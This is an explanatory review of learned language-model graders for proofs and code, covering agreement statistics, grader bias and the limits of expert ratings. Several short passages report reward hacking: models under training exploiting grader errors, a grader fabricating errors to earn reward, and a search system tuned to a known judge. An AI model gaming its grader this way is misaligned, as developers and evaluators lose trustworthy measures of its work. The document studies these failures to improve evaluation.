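# Learned models as graders of reasoning and code: what correlation with experts does and does not justify

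## What a learned grader is and the argument for trusting it

A learned grader is a model that scores the work of other models, such as a mathematical proof, a chain of reasoning or a change to a program. The grader is nearly always a large language model. Developers use one when no mechanical check can settle how good the work is. Papers also call it a judge, a verifier, an autograder or a reward model. The usual argument for trusting a learned grader is that its scores correlate with those of human experts, meaning that work the experts rate highly tends to get high scores from the grader too. How much trust this correlation justifies depends on how people use the scores.

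*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested language models on problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. One problem asks for a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for all positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A model started from the true fact that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt. It then replaced the sum in the given condition with this smaller quantity and concluded that eight times the fourth root of xyzt is at least xyzt. This step is invalid because knowing that A ≥ B and A ≥ C does not imply that B ≥ C. For example, x = 100 with y = z = t = 1 meets the condition (206 against 100) but not the conclusion (about 25 against 100). The human expert gave the proof 0 out of 7, but the automatic grader accepted the step even though it had a correct reference solution. Checking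 the final answer against a key would not help here, because the problem states the conclusion and both correct and incorrect proofs end with it.

Code can be graded by running it, but code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to merge. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a task in a large open-source JavaScript library: write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting characters such as a family emoji, which a computer stores as several symbols joined together. An AI agent's version passed the maintainers' thorough tests. However, it was wordy, did not use a function the library already had for part of the job, checked its inputs redundantly, and lacked adequate documentation and tests of its own. METR's reviewers estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing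 PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

Experts can judge both cases, but slowly. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for that METR study. Luong and colleagues describe expert graders as "both costly and difficult to source", and the grading benchmark they released contains 1,000 human grades. Training can require far more. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems; sixty attempts at each would produce more than a million proofs. Even on a single hard problem, their finished system starts with 64 candidate proofs and grades each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings before it revises anything.

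### Kinds of grader

The simplest kind of learned grader is a general-purpose model with a prompt. Luong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro without training it to grade. They gave it the problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines for that problem and the candidate proof, and instructed it to end with a score of 7, 6, 1 or 0.

Other developers train the grader on expert scores. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians mark proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then rewarded the grader by 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ the grader's, so a prediction half a point off gets half the reward. But the grader could get full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score while reporting errors that did not exist. So they trained a second grader to check whether the reported errors existed,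 and multiplied the reward by its score. The average quality of the written analyses, as scored by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted proof scores stayed the same. The size of the gain is uncertain because the second grader had also supplied part of the reward. Still, the result shows that two graders can match expert scores equally well and differ in how good their reasons are.

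A rubric checker works through a written list of criteria, often weighted, and combines the separate verdicts into a score. Code graders often work this way. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of language models as judges in software engineering, describes one system that reports what share of a task's requirements a program satisfies and another that uses different models to judge correctness and readability. Some graders can also use tools. In one study in the review, letting the grader run the code raised its agreement with the known correct verdicts from below 42% to about 72%.

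These kinds of grader overlap, since a prompted model may well have a rubric in its prompt. Any of them can score a single piece of work, compare two, or rank a list, with or without a reference answer.

### Three uses, and how training works

People use learned graders to report results, to pick the best of several answers, and to supply the reward in training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which presents a method for solving competition problems, reports numbers that come mostly from the DeepMind grader. In work by He and colleagues, a grader trained on more than five million human judgments re-ranked ten programs per task from other models. Keeping only the top-ranked program raised one model's success rate from 21.2% to 31.1%. Shao and colleagues use their grader for all three purposes.

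Developers use learned graders in training through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many thousands of problems, this pushes the model towards whatever raises the average reward. Formally, training looks for the model π that maximises the expected value E[R(X, Y)], where X is a problem, Y is the model's attempt at it and R is the reward. Where a problem has a short answer, R can come from a mechanical comparison with the known answer. Shao and colleagues give two reasons why this breaks down for proofs: a model can reach a right answer through flawed logic, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. The reward has to evaluate the whole argument, as *ProofVerifier* (2026) also observes, so developers use a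 learned grader's score as R. That score is a proxy reward, the only term in the formula that represents the proof's true quality.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, an instrument can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same reading. Validity is whether its readings measure what people say they measure and support the use people make of them. A bathroom scale that shows the same number three times in a row is reliable, but if that number is three kilograms too high, it is not a valid measure of body weight. Even an accurate scale is a poor measure of fitness. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

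The heavy scale also shows why correlation and agreement need separate names. Its readings for a family correlate perfectly with their true weights, because adding three kilograms to every weight preserves the order and spacing, but none of the readings agrees with the true weight. The DeepMind grader has a similar fault. Luong and colleagues report that it tends to overestimate scores, though its scores correlate highly with those of their experts.

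Thomas and colleagues point out that correlation can also mislead when two measures both depend on a third factor. For instance, a formula for rating search results might match users' clicks because both depend on whether the search terms appear in the page's title, in which case neither would measure relevance.

### The argument in five premises

Papers that rely on a learned grader tend to justify it in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the reasoning needs five premises:

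1. The experts' ratings measure the quality we care about.
2. The grader agrees with those ratings on a sample of work.
3. It agrees at the level the use requires: on the averages of whole models if the aim is to rank models, on each single answer if the aim is to accept or reject answers.
4. The agreement carries over to new work, including harder problems and the output of newer models.
5. The agreement survives when developers train models to score well with the grader.

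A published correlation is direct evidence for premise 2. The others need evidence of their own.

Using a grader to report results requires premises 1 to 4. To support its scores for a new method, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* cites a correlation of 0.93 between the DeepMind grader and human judges. Luong and colleagues calculated that figure from the average scores of 14 models, none of which was the new method, so it doesn't settle premises 3 and 4 by itself. The paper also reports that experts blindly graded one full run for each of two underlying models and gave scores highly consistent with the grader's. This checks the grader on the same work whose scores the paper reports, which few justifications do.

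*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) measured how often various graders gave the right verdict on 168 answers to mathematical problems. One model was right on 160 of them (95.24%), and the paper concludes that it could provide accurate reward during reinforcement learning. But none of those answers came from a model trained to satisfy that grader, and such training changes the answers a model gives. A model under training may find that it can raise its score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking, and eight errors in 168 may be enough for this to begin. The paper does compare training runs with different graders, and the choice of grader mattered a good deal where the answers were complex. But it also used a model-based grader for the final evaluation, so the comparison would not reveal a weakness that the training and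 evaluation graders shared.

Picking the best of several answers lies in between. It needs premises 1 to 4, with agreement on single answers. It also makes the fifth somewhat less likely to hold, because choosing the top-scoring answer out of many favours those the grader has overrated.

### Has adoption outrun validation?

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that researchers adopted language models as judges before anyone had properly examined their reliability and validity. It questions four assumptions.

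- **That the models can stand in for human judgment.** Early studies rested their case on correlation with human ratings, and the ratings themselves may be poor. Definitions of the criteria vary from study to study, or are missing. On one much-used benchmark for text summaries, the original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, while later papers gave their model judges different definitions and scales running from 1–3 to 1–100.
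- **That the models are capable evaluators.** They often substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt, and can be swayed by an answer's length or its position in a list. In one study small changes in wording led safety judges to pass up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless.
- **That they scale.** When related models write the training data and grade the results, they tend to favour their own family's output, and the line between training and testing blurs.
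- **That they are cost-effective.** Researchers once praised online crowdwork as cheap and scalable too, and the quality of its data later declined. The usual comparison also leaves out costs to displaced workers and to the environment.

The first of these bears on premises 1 and 2, the second mostly on premise 4, and the third on premise 5. Chehbouni and colleagues take their cases from summaries, data annotation and safety, where people disagree about what good work is. But Luong and colleagues say that human graders' scores for olympiad proofs are usually quite consistent, so the complaint about human ratings probably has less force for proofs than for code quality, which is partly a matter of taste. The complaint about training applies to both. Chehbouni and colleagues do not want to abolish these judges, and they see value in sparing human annotators harmful material.

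There is a strong practical case for learned graders. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had several models grade olympiad proofs using a reference solution. A cheap open model cost $0.0016 per proof and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.162, or about $1,600 and $162,000 for a million proofs. The better cheap models and the expensive ones matched the experts' pass or fail decisions on 84% to 88% of proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders were right 90.4% of the time and GPT-5 89.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. He et al. cite a study of bug reports in which human evaluators became less accurate as they tired, while the model's accuracy held steady.

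Thomas and colleagues also argue that models should be compared fairly with human raters. Most large evaluations already rely on raters who are neither the users nor the experts whose opinion matters, and these raters also have biases and take shortcuts. When a model disagrees with such a rater, either could be wrong. A critic of the model therefore has to show that it errs more often than these raters do, measured against the judgment of someone properly qualified.

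This answers much of the objection to using graders for reports, provided somebody does the measuring, but it does not justify doing without experts. Grayzel warns that "agreement is not verification." The strictest rule in that study passed a proof only if three models all passed it, and experts still judged about one in seven of those passes wrong. Luong and colleagues, whose grader others now cite, based their own main results on human grading and recommend the grader as a supplement to it.

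The practical case for a learned grader is weakest when systems are designed to score well on it. Thomas and colleagues describe an example from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Two researchers learned that a particular language-model judge would be used in 2024 and submitted a system that simply re-ordered its results according to that judge's output, and it rated well.

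## Measuring agreement between a grader and experts

Premise 2 of the argument is that a grader agrees with expert ratings on a sample of work. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 recent papers and found that the papers support such claims with a mixture of statistics and almost never explain how they handled ties or unusable answers. The choice of statistic matters because the same grader can score perfectly on one and zero on another.

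### When the grader gives scores

Suppose experts give six proofs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points out of 7, and a grader gives the same proofs 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The grader's scores have the same order and spacing as the experts' scores, but each is two points too high.

Pearson correlation, written r, is what most papers mean by "correlation". It measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the experts' and the grader's scores for proof i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of each, then

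r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. The formula uses each score's distance from its own rater's average, so the two extra points cancel out and r is exactly 1. Stretching or squeezing the scale cancels out too, so a grader that gave 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 would also get 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores, and it is also 1 here.

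Exact agreement is the share of items on which both scores are the same, and here it is 0. If the pass mark is 6, the grader passes two of the proofs and the experts pass none. Correlation does not reflect these differences, but exact agreement is also crude because it treats a miss of one point the same as a miss of seven.

Two other statistics account for how far the grader's score is from the expert's. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − D/C, where D is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same item, and C is the average squared difference if we pair expert scores with grader scores at random. In the example, D is 4 and C is about 9.8, so kappa is 0.59.

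The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between the raters' averages and leftover noise. For the six proofs, the three parts are 3.5, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. Some papers use a "consistency" ICC, which leaves out the differences between raters and would be 1 here. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, point out that a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic bias, so both are worth computing.

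Like Pearson correlation, the ICC also depends on how much the items differ in quality. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the average scores of six models with those of twelve graduate students. On a 0–5 scale, the two groups differed by about 10% of the scale both when they rated summaries and when they rated the similarity of sentence pairs. Yet the ICC was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.91 for the sentence pairs, presumably because the summaries were closer to each other in quality. Testing a grader on a mixture of excellent and very bad proofs will likewise inflate its correlation with experts.

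### When the grader accepts or rejects

Suppose experts and a grader review the same 100 patches (proposed changes to a program). The experts accept 20. The grader accepts 25, including 15 that the experts also accepted.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Experts reject | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 patches, or 85%. But both reject most patches, so they would often agree by luck. If the grader's verdicts had nothing to do with the experts', both would accept a patch 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time and both would reject it 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, which makes 65% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

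κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

So the grader covers a little over half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

The Pearson correlation of these verdicts, counting accept as 1 and reject as 0, is 0.58. Rao and Callison-Burch show that with two possible verdicts, Spearman correlation and three other commonly reported statistics (Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation) always equal the Pearson correlation, so reporting all five gives no more information than reporting one. Kappa does add information, because it drops below that number when the grader and the experts accept different shares of the work. The drop is tiny here because 25 is close to 20.

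Agreement, kappa and correlation don't distinguish wrongly accepted patches from wrongly rejected ones. All three would stay the same if the grader had wrongly accepted 5 patches and wrongly rejected 10, instead of the other way round. But if a team merged every patch the grader accepted, 25% of the merged patches would be bad, compared with 40% in the original example.

| Statistic | Six proofs | 100 patches | What it ignores |
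|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.58 | Constant bias; stretching of the scale |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.58 | Everything except the order |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 85% | Luck; the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.13 | 0.57 | The size of a miss; which kind of error is commoner |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.59 | 0.57 | Whether errors run high or low; the pass mark |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.64 | 0.57 | Whether errors run high or low; the pass mark |

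### The base-rate trap

Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all the work is bad or nearly all of it is good. Grayzel shows this with a baseline that fails every proof without reading it. Experts passed only 94 of the 435 AI-written proofs in ProofBench, so the baseline agrees with them on the other 341 (78.4%). Its kappa is 0 because chance alone would produce that much agreement.

The three real graders in the same test reached between 87.8% and 90.3% agreement, with kappas from 0.61 to 0.73. They clearly do something useful, but 88% agreement is less impressive given that a grader can reach 78% without evaluating anything.

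Raw agreement is also a poor way to compare a grader's performance across test sets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three graders, agreed with experts on 87.3% of proofs in the DeepMind grading benchmark, where experts passed 34%, and on 87.8% in ProofBench, where they passed 22%. Its agreement rate was slightly higher on ProofBench, but its kappa was lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.72 on the DeepMind benchmark. On ProofBench it rejected about 40% of the proofs that experts had passed, but there were so few of these that the rejections hardly affected the agreement rate.

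Grayzel therefore treats kappa as the figure to compare across test sets. Kappa is better for this than raw agreement, but it also depends on the base rate. The grader in the patch example accepts 75% of good patches and 12.5% of bad ones. If experts accepted only 5% of patches instead of 20%, and the grader kept the same error rates, agreement would rise to 87% while kappa would fall from 0.57 to 0.31. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Publishing the base rate and both error rates gets around it, because readers can then work out what to expect on their own mix of work.

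### Twenty-one graders on three test sets

*Judging the Judges* found in 2024 that raw agreement barely distinguished the graders it compared, although chance-corrected agreement did. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. In all three of their test sets, a grader chooses between two answers. MT-Bench has human preferences between chatbot answers and allows ties, JudgeBench has pairs labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has pairs in which people chose one answer and rejected the other.

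Kappa was lower than raw agreement for every grader on every test set. The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench.

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues blame for these gaps, can't explain most of the gap on MT-Bench. With three verdicts in roughly equal use, chance agreement is about one third, and 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, the two figures cover different items. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the gap probably reflects how badly the graders did on ties. ProofBench shows that skewed labels raise chance agreement, whereas Norman and colleagues say balanced labels do.

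RewardBench is a simpler case. It has two verdicts, each correct half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is roughly twice the agreement minus one. An agreement of 92% becomes a kappa of 0.84. This correction is worth making because it shows more accurately how far a grader is from guessing, but it does little to change which grader looks best, since it affects all of them almost equally. The choice of test set affected the rankings far more. Kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, and several graders moved ten or more ranks.

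Norman and colleagues tested consistency by giving most of the graders the same comparisons three to five times, and tested position bias by swapping the order of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader, with a reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it heavily favoured one position. Across pairs shown in both orders, it chose the answer in that position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias.

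A grader can be perfectly repeatable without being accurate, for example by always picking the answer on the left. High repeatability was also likely because all the graders ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Position bias tends to be worse on difficult material. In the median grader, swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

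Length was less of a problem, as the correlation between a grader's verdict and the difference in length between the answers was below 0.011 for all 21 models, though Norman and colleagues used only one prompt. They also switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models may do better as graders in normal use.

### Severity

Some real graders also mark consistently too high or too low, a habit called severity in educational testing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity in twelve models that marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

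The twelve models had similar correlations with the human marks, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 189 points below the human average (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B). Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, so someone choosing between them on correlation alone would not know that their average marks differed by 149 points.

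Trained people differ much less in severity than models do. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven models will spread out more than two people, but the models' severity was still 8 to 15 times as variable as the raters' when measured by standard deviation, which allows for this.

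A grader's severity does the most damage when there is a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average bias from 100 essays with human marks and corrected for it. This cut wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Averaging several runs of the grader makes its marks more consistent but does not remove the bias.

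A single correction also assumes that the grader is equally severe with good and bad work. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on the better essays. On another set they were harsher on the weaker ones, and the last set showed no clear pattern.

The human marks for the Portuguese essays come from unidentified graders at online correction services, so each model's absolute severity is uncertain. The 219-point spread between models does not depend on those marks. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with humans, but found no change larger than chance could produce, although the test could have missed small changes. So severity clearly matters when people use the scores themselves, but may matter little when they only want to choose a grader. A model's severity also changed between versions.

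Grayzel's data show the same pattern in proof grading. On 400 proofs marked out of 7, Gemma-4-31B's marks averaged 0.51 points above the experts', and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's averaged 0.79 points below. On the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, their Spearman correlations with the experts were 0.74 and 0.73. But Gemma passed 183 proofs that the experts had failed, and DeepSeek only about 63, so choosing between them on correlation alone could roughly triple the number of bad proofs accepted.

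### The choice of scale

Agreement also depends on the scale raters use. Li and colleagues had their students and models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, all allowing fractions. The ICC between the two groups' average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Each group's averages were highly reliable on every scale, with ICCs of at least 0.94, so what changed was how well the two groups matched each other.

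The best scale varied by task. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for chatbot answers and on 0–100 for sentence similarity. The difference between 0–5 and 0–100 is also small for a sample of 150 items, and all the human raters were graduate students, so the results give little reason to mark proofs out of 5. Models do not simply rescale their scores when the scale changes. When Li and colleagues compared the same model's scores on the three scales, the average ICC was 0.96 for questions about moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot answers. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the scale used to measure it, and a developer who changes the scale should measure agreement again.

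A coarse scale can itself create errors. Grayzel's graders could give a proof only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the experts used the whole range from 0 to 7. The experts had given a 4 or 5 to 32 of the 45 proofs that the strictest rule wrongly passed. A grader that judges a proof mostly right but incomplete has to give it either a 1 or a passing score of 6.

### What a report should state

A report on a learned grader should give a correlation, a chance-corrected figure such as kappa, the mean bias, the full error table, and an interval around each estimate. It should also specify whether the comparison uses single answers or averages, because averaging over many items can greatly raise a correlation. Disagreement among the experts limits how high the measured agreement can be.

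*SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models clarify vague scientific requests, checks two graders against people on 80 cases and matches the statistics to the type of score. It uses kappa with intervals and exact agreement for yes-or-no verdicts, quadratic weighted kappa for ordered ratings, and both Spearman correlation and average error for continuous scores. These statistics show where agreement is weak. On one of the two main measures, both graders had a kappa of only 0.47, with 71.2% exact agreement.

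If a grader uses a rubric, the report should also say how it combines agreement across the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion with a kappa of 0.9 that 80% of answers meet, and a hard one with a kappa of 0.2 that 5% meet. Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. If the grader may answer "cannot assess", the report should say how often it did, because dropping those cases can make the grader look more accurate than it is.

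The error table is useful for more than describing the grader, because it allows readers to correct the results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the share of work that an imperfect grader will accept:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here θ is the share of work that is really good, q₁ is the share of good work that the grader accepts, and q₀ is the share of bad work that it rejects. In the patch example, θ is 0.20, q₁ is 0.75 and q₀ is 0.875, so p is 0.25, which overstates the model's quality. If 60% of another model's patches were good, the same grader would accept only 50%, which would understate that model's quality. Solving the formula for θ removes the bias if q₁ and q₀ are correct.

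A correction for a grader's errors on one model's work may not be right for a different model's work. Fiedler tested two graders on answers to biology questions from two models, and both graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Using one correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was the better one. Developers who compare models therefore need some expert labels for each model.

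Intervals are often much wider than people expect. If the 100 patches are independent, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.57 runs from about 0.38 to 0.76. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the interval for a corrected pass rate needs to cover the uncertainty from two limited samples, the work that the grader scored and the work that experts labelled to estimate the grader's error rates.

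Items are often not independent either. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 for a grader used in training, based on 664 verdicts about single criteria from only 100 attempts at problems. If the grader misreads an attempt, it may get several criteria wrong at once. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend resampling whole attempts instead of single verdicts when computing the interval. Grayzel similarly resampled whole problems, because the 200 proofs in the main comparison came from only 30 problems.

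## Expert ratings as the standard

All the statistics in the previous section treat the experts' ratings as correct. Premise 1 of the argument is that the ratings measure the quality we care about, which would justify this treatment. The premise can fail if experts disagree with one another, because any single rating then depends partly on chance, or if they agree about something other than quality. Disagreement is easier to deal with because it is visible in the data.

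### How much experts disagree

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on research-level mathematics. The mathematician who wrote each problem graded the proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution), without knowing which model wrote them. To check this grading, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades matched in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40. Graders agreed on whether the final result was correct 93.7% of the time, but on whether the logic was faulty only 66.7% of the time.

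The benchmark's own grades are probably better than these figures suggest. Schmitt and colleagues found that the second grader sometimes marked a good solution as wrong because they didn't know that a result the model cited exists and applies. The problem's author is less likely to make that mistake. Kappa also treats near misses as full disagreements, and the 144 pairs come from only 18 questions. Even so, when a learned grader is tested against one mathematician's grades, another mathematician would probably change many of those grades.

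Disagreement also depends on the kind of argument. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who were divided over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but strongly agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods.

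People seem to be less consistent about code. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) had 28 people each grade 40 Java assignments by beginners. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. Even tentative conclusions usually require 0.667. One assignment appeared twice, and of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Professional maintainers know their own projects much better than these graders knew the assignments, but METR found that maintainers re-accepted only 68% of patches their projects had already merged.

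### The ceiling on correlation

Even if a grader's scores matched the true quality of every proof, they would not correlate perfectly with a panel's average ratings, because those averages contain the raters' random errors. The highest correlation the scores could reach depends on the panel's reliability, which is the expected correlation between its averages and those of another panel of the same size and kind.

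If R₁ is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

The ceiling on a grader's correlation with the panel is √Rₖ. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) estimates R₁ at 0.453 for a panel of three experts who rated news summaries for relevance. So R₃ = (3 × 0.453) / (1 + 2 × 0.453) = 1.359/1.906 = 0.713, and the ceiling is about 0.84. A grader with a correlation of 0.80 against this panel is therefore close to the maximum. A correlation of 0.90 would be a reason to look for a mistake, or for a quirk that the grader and the experts share.

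Adding raters with the same R₁ helps, but with diminishing returns:

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.453 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.805 | 0.897 |
| 12 | 0.909 | 0.953 |

The square root comes from the fact that a perfect grader adds no noise of its own. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive it for ratings of audio and video. Let Y be an item's true quality and X the panel's average rating of it. If the raters' errors are independent and average out to zero, then

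Var(X) = Var(Y) + v/k

where v is the average variance of a single rating around the true quality. Two panels of this kind correlate at Var(Y)/Var(X), which is the reliability. The true quality Y correlates with X at √(Var(Y)/Var(X)), which is higher because only one of the two sets of scores is noisy.

An estimated ceiling can be checked, because its square should match the correlation between two similar panels. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) split the raters of 4,974 speech clips into two groups. One group's ratings predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the groups, and the actual correlation was 0.801. The prediction was less accurate for a much noisier set of clips (0.258 predicted, 0.297 actual). *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the same formulas for human judgments about meaning, and a separate estimate from split groups of raters gave ceilings within 0.005 of the originals.

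### Correcting for noise

Dividing a grader's observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what its correlation would be if the panel had unlimited raters of the same kind. Narayanan's largest grader correlated at 0.594 with the experts' relevance ratings, so its estimated correlation with such a panel is 0.594/0.845 = 0.70.

The correction helps show whether a low correlation comes from the grader or the ratings. Cumlin examined a model that predicts the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with listeners was 0.873 overall but only 0.392 on clips with bursts of distortion. Listeners were also less consistent about those clips, so the ceiling fell from 0.954 to 0.701. After correction, the two correlations are about 0.92 and 0.56. Noisy ratings explain some of the drop, but the model still seems to be worse at judging clips with bursts.

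When reliability is very low, the correction becomes unreliable too. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges of work tasks, split a pool of human raters in half and found a correlation of only 0.049 between the two halves' average ratings by occupation. That implies a ceiling of about 0.30, but the interval around the correlation ran from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be between 0.14 and 0.40. The paper presents this ceiling as context that depends on assumptions, not as a universal limit.

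The ceiling is also far above what a single human rater achieves. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) analyses fluency scores from 80 trained raters. The average of their scores has a reliability of 0.979, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. A single rater's scores correlated with that average at only 0.62, close to the 0.60 that theory predicts from √(R₁ × R₈₀), where R₁ and R₈₀ are the reliabilities of one rater and of the average. A grader that correlated with the average at 0.80 would be well below the ceiling but ahead of a single rater. The paper also warns against treating its own model's noise-corrected score, 0.83, as a human target.

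### When disagreement flatters the grader

Papers often compare a grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. This comparison can favour the grader, so matching human agreement does not by itself show that it can replace a person. With an R₁ of 0.453, two human raters would correlate at 0.453, while a noise-free grader could reach 0.673 with either of them. Comparing the grader with the majority or average of several people gives it a further advantage, because a combined rating is less noisy than one person's.

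*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can hide. In one dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs, five people labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the majority human label and the label Claude 3 Sonnet gave most often. Judging by these two numbers, the model was as good as a person.

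Elangovan and colleagues then grouped the pairs by how much people had agreed. On the most disputed 16%, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 between the model and the majority. On the 58% where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was 0.83. The people's alpha on those pairs is 1 by construction, so it is more useful to know that the model gave a different label from all five people on 11% of them. The model agreed with people least on the disputed pairs, as expected from the ceiling, but people's agreement with each other fell even further, which made the model look good by comparison.

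If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer, even a random one, has to match one of them. In a simulation by Elangovan and colleagues, a random labeller appeared to do as well as people when enough items were disputed.

They recommend reporting results separately for items people agree on and items people disagree on. For proofs, this would separate clear errors, where the grader passes work that every expert rejects, from cases where the experts are split.

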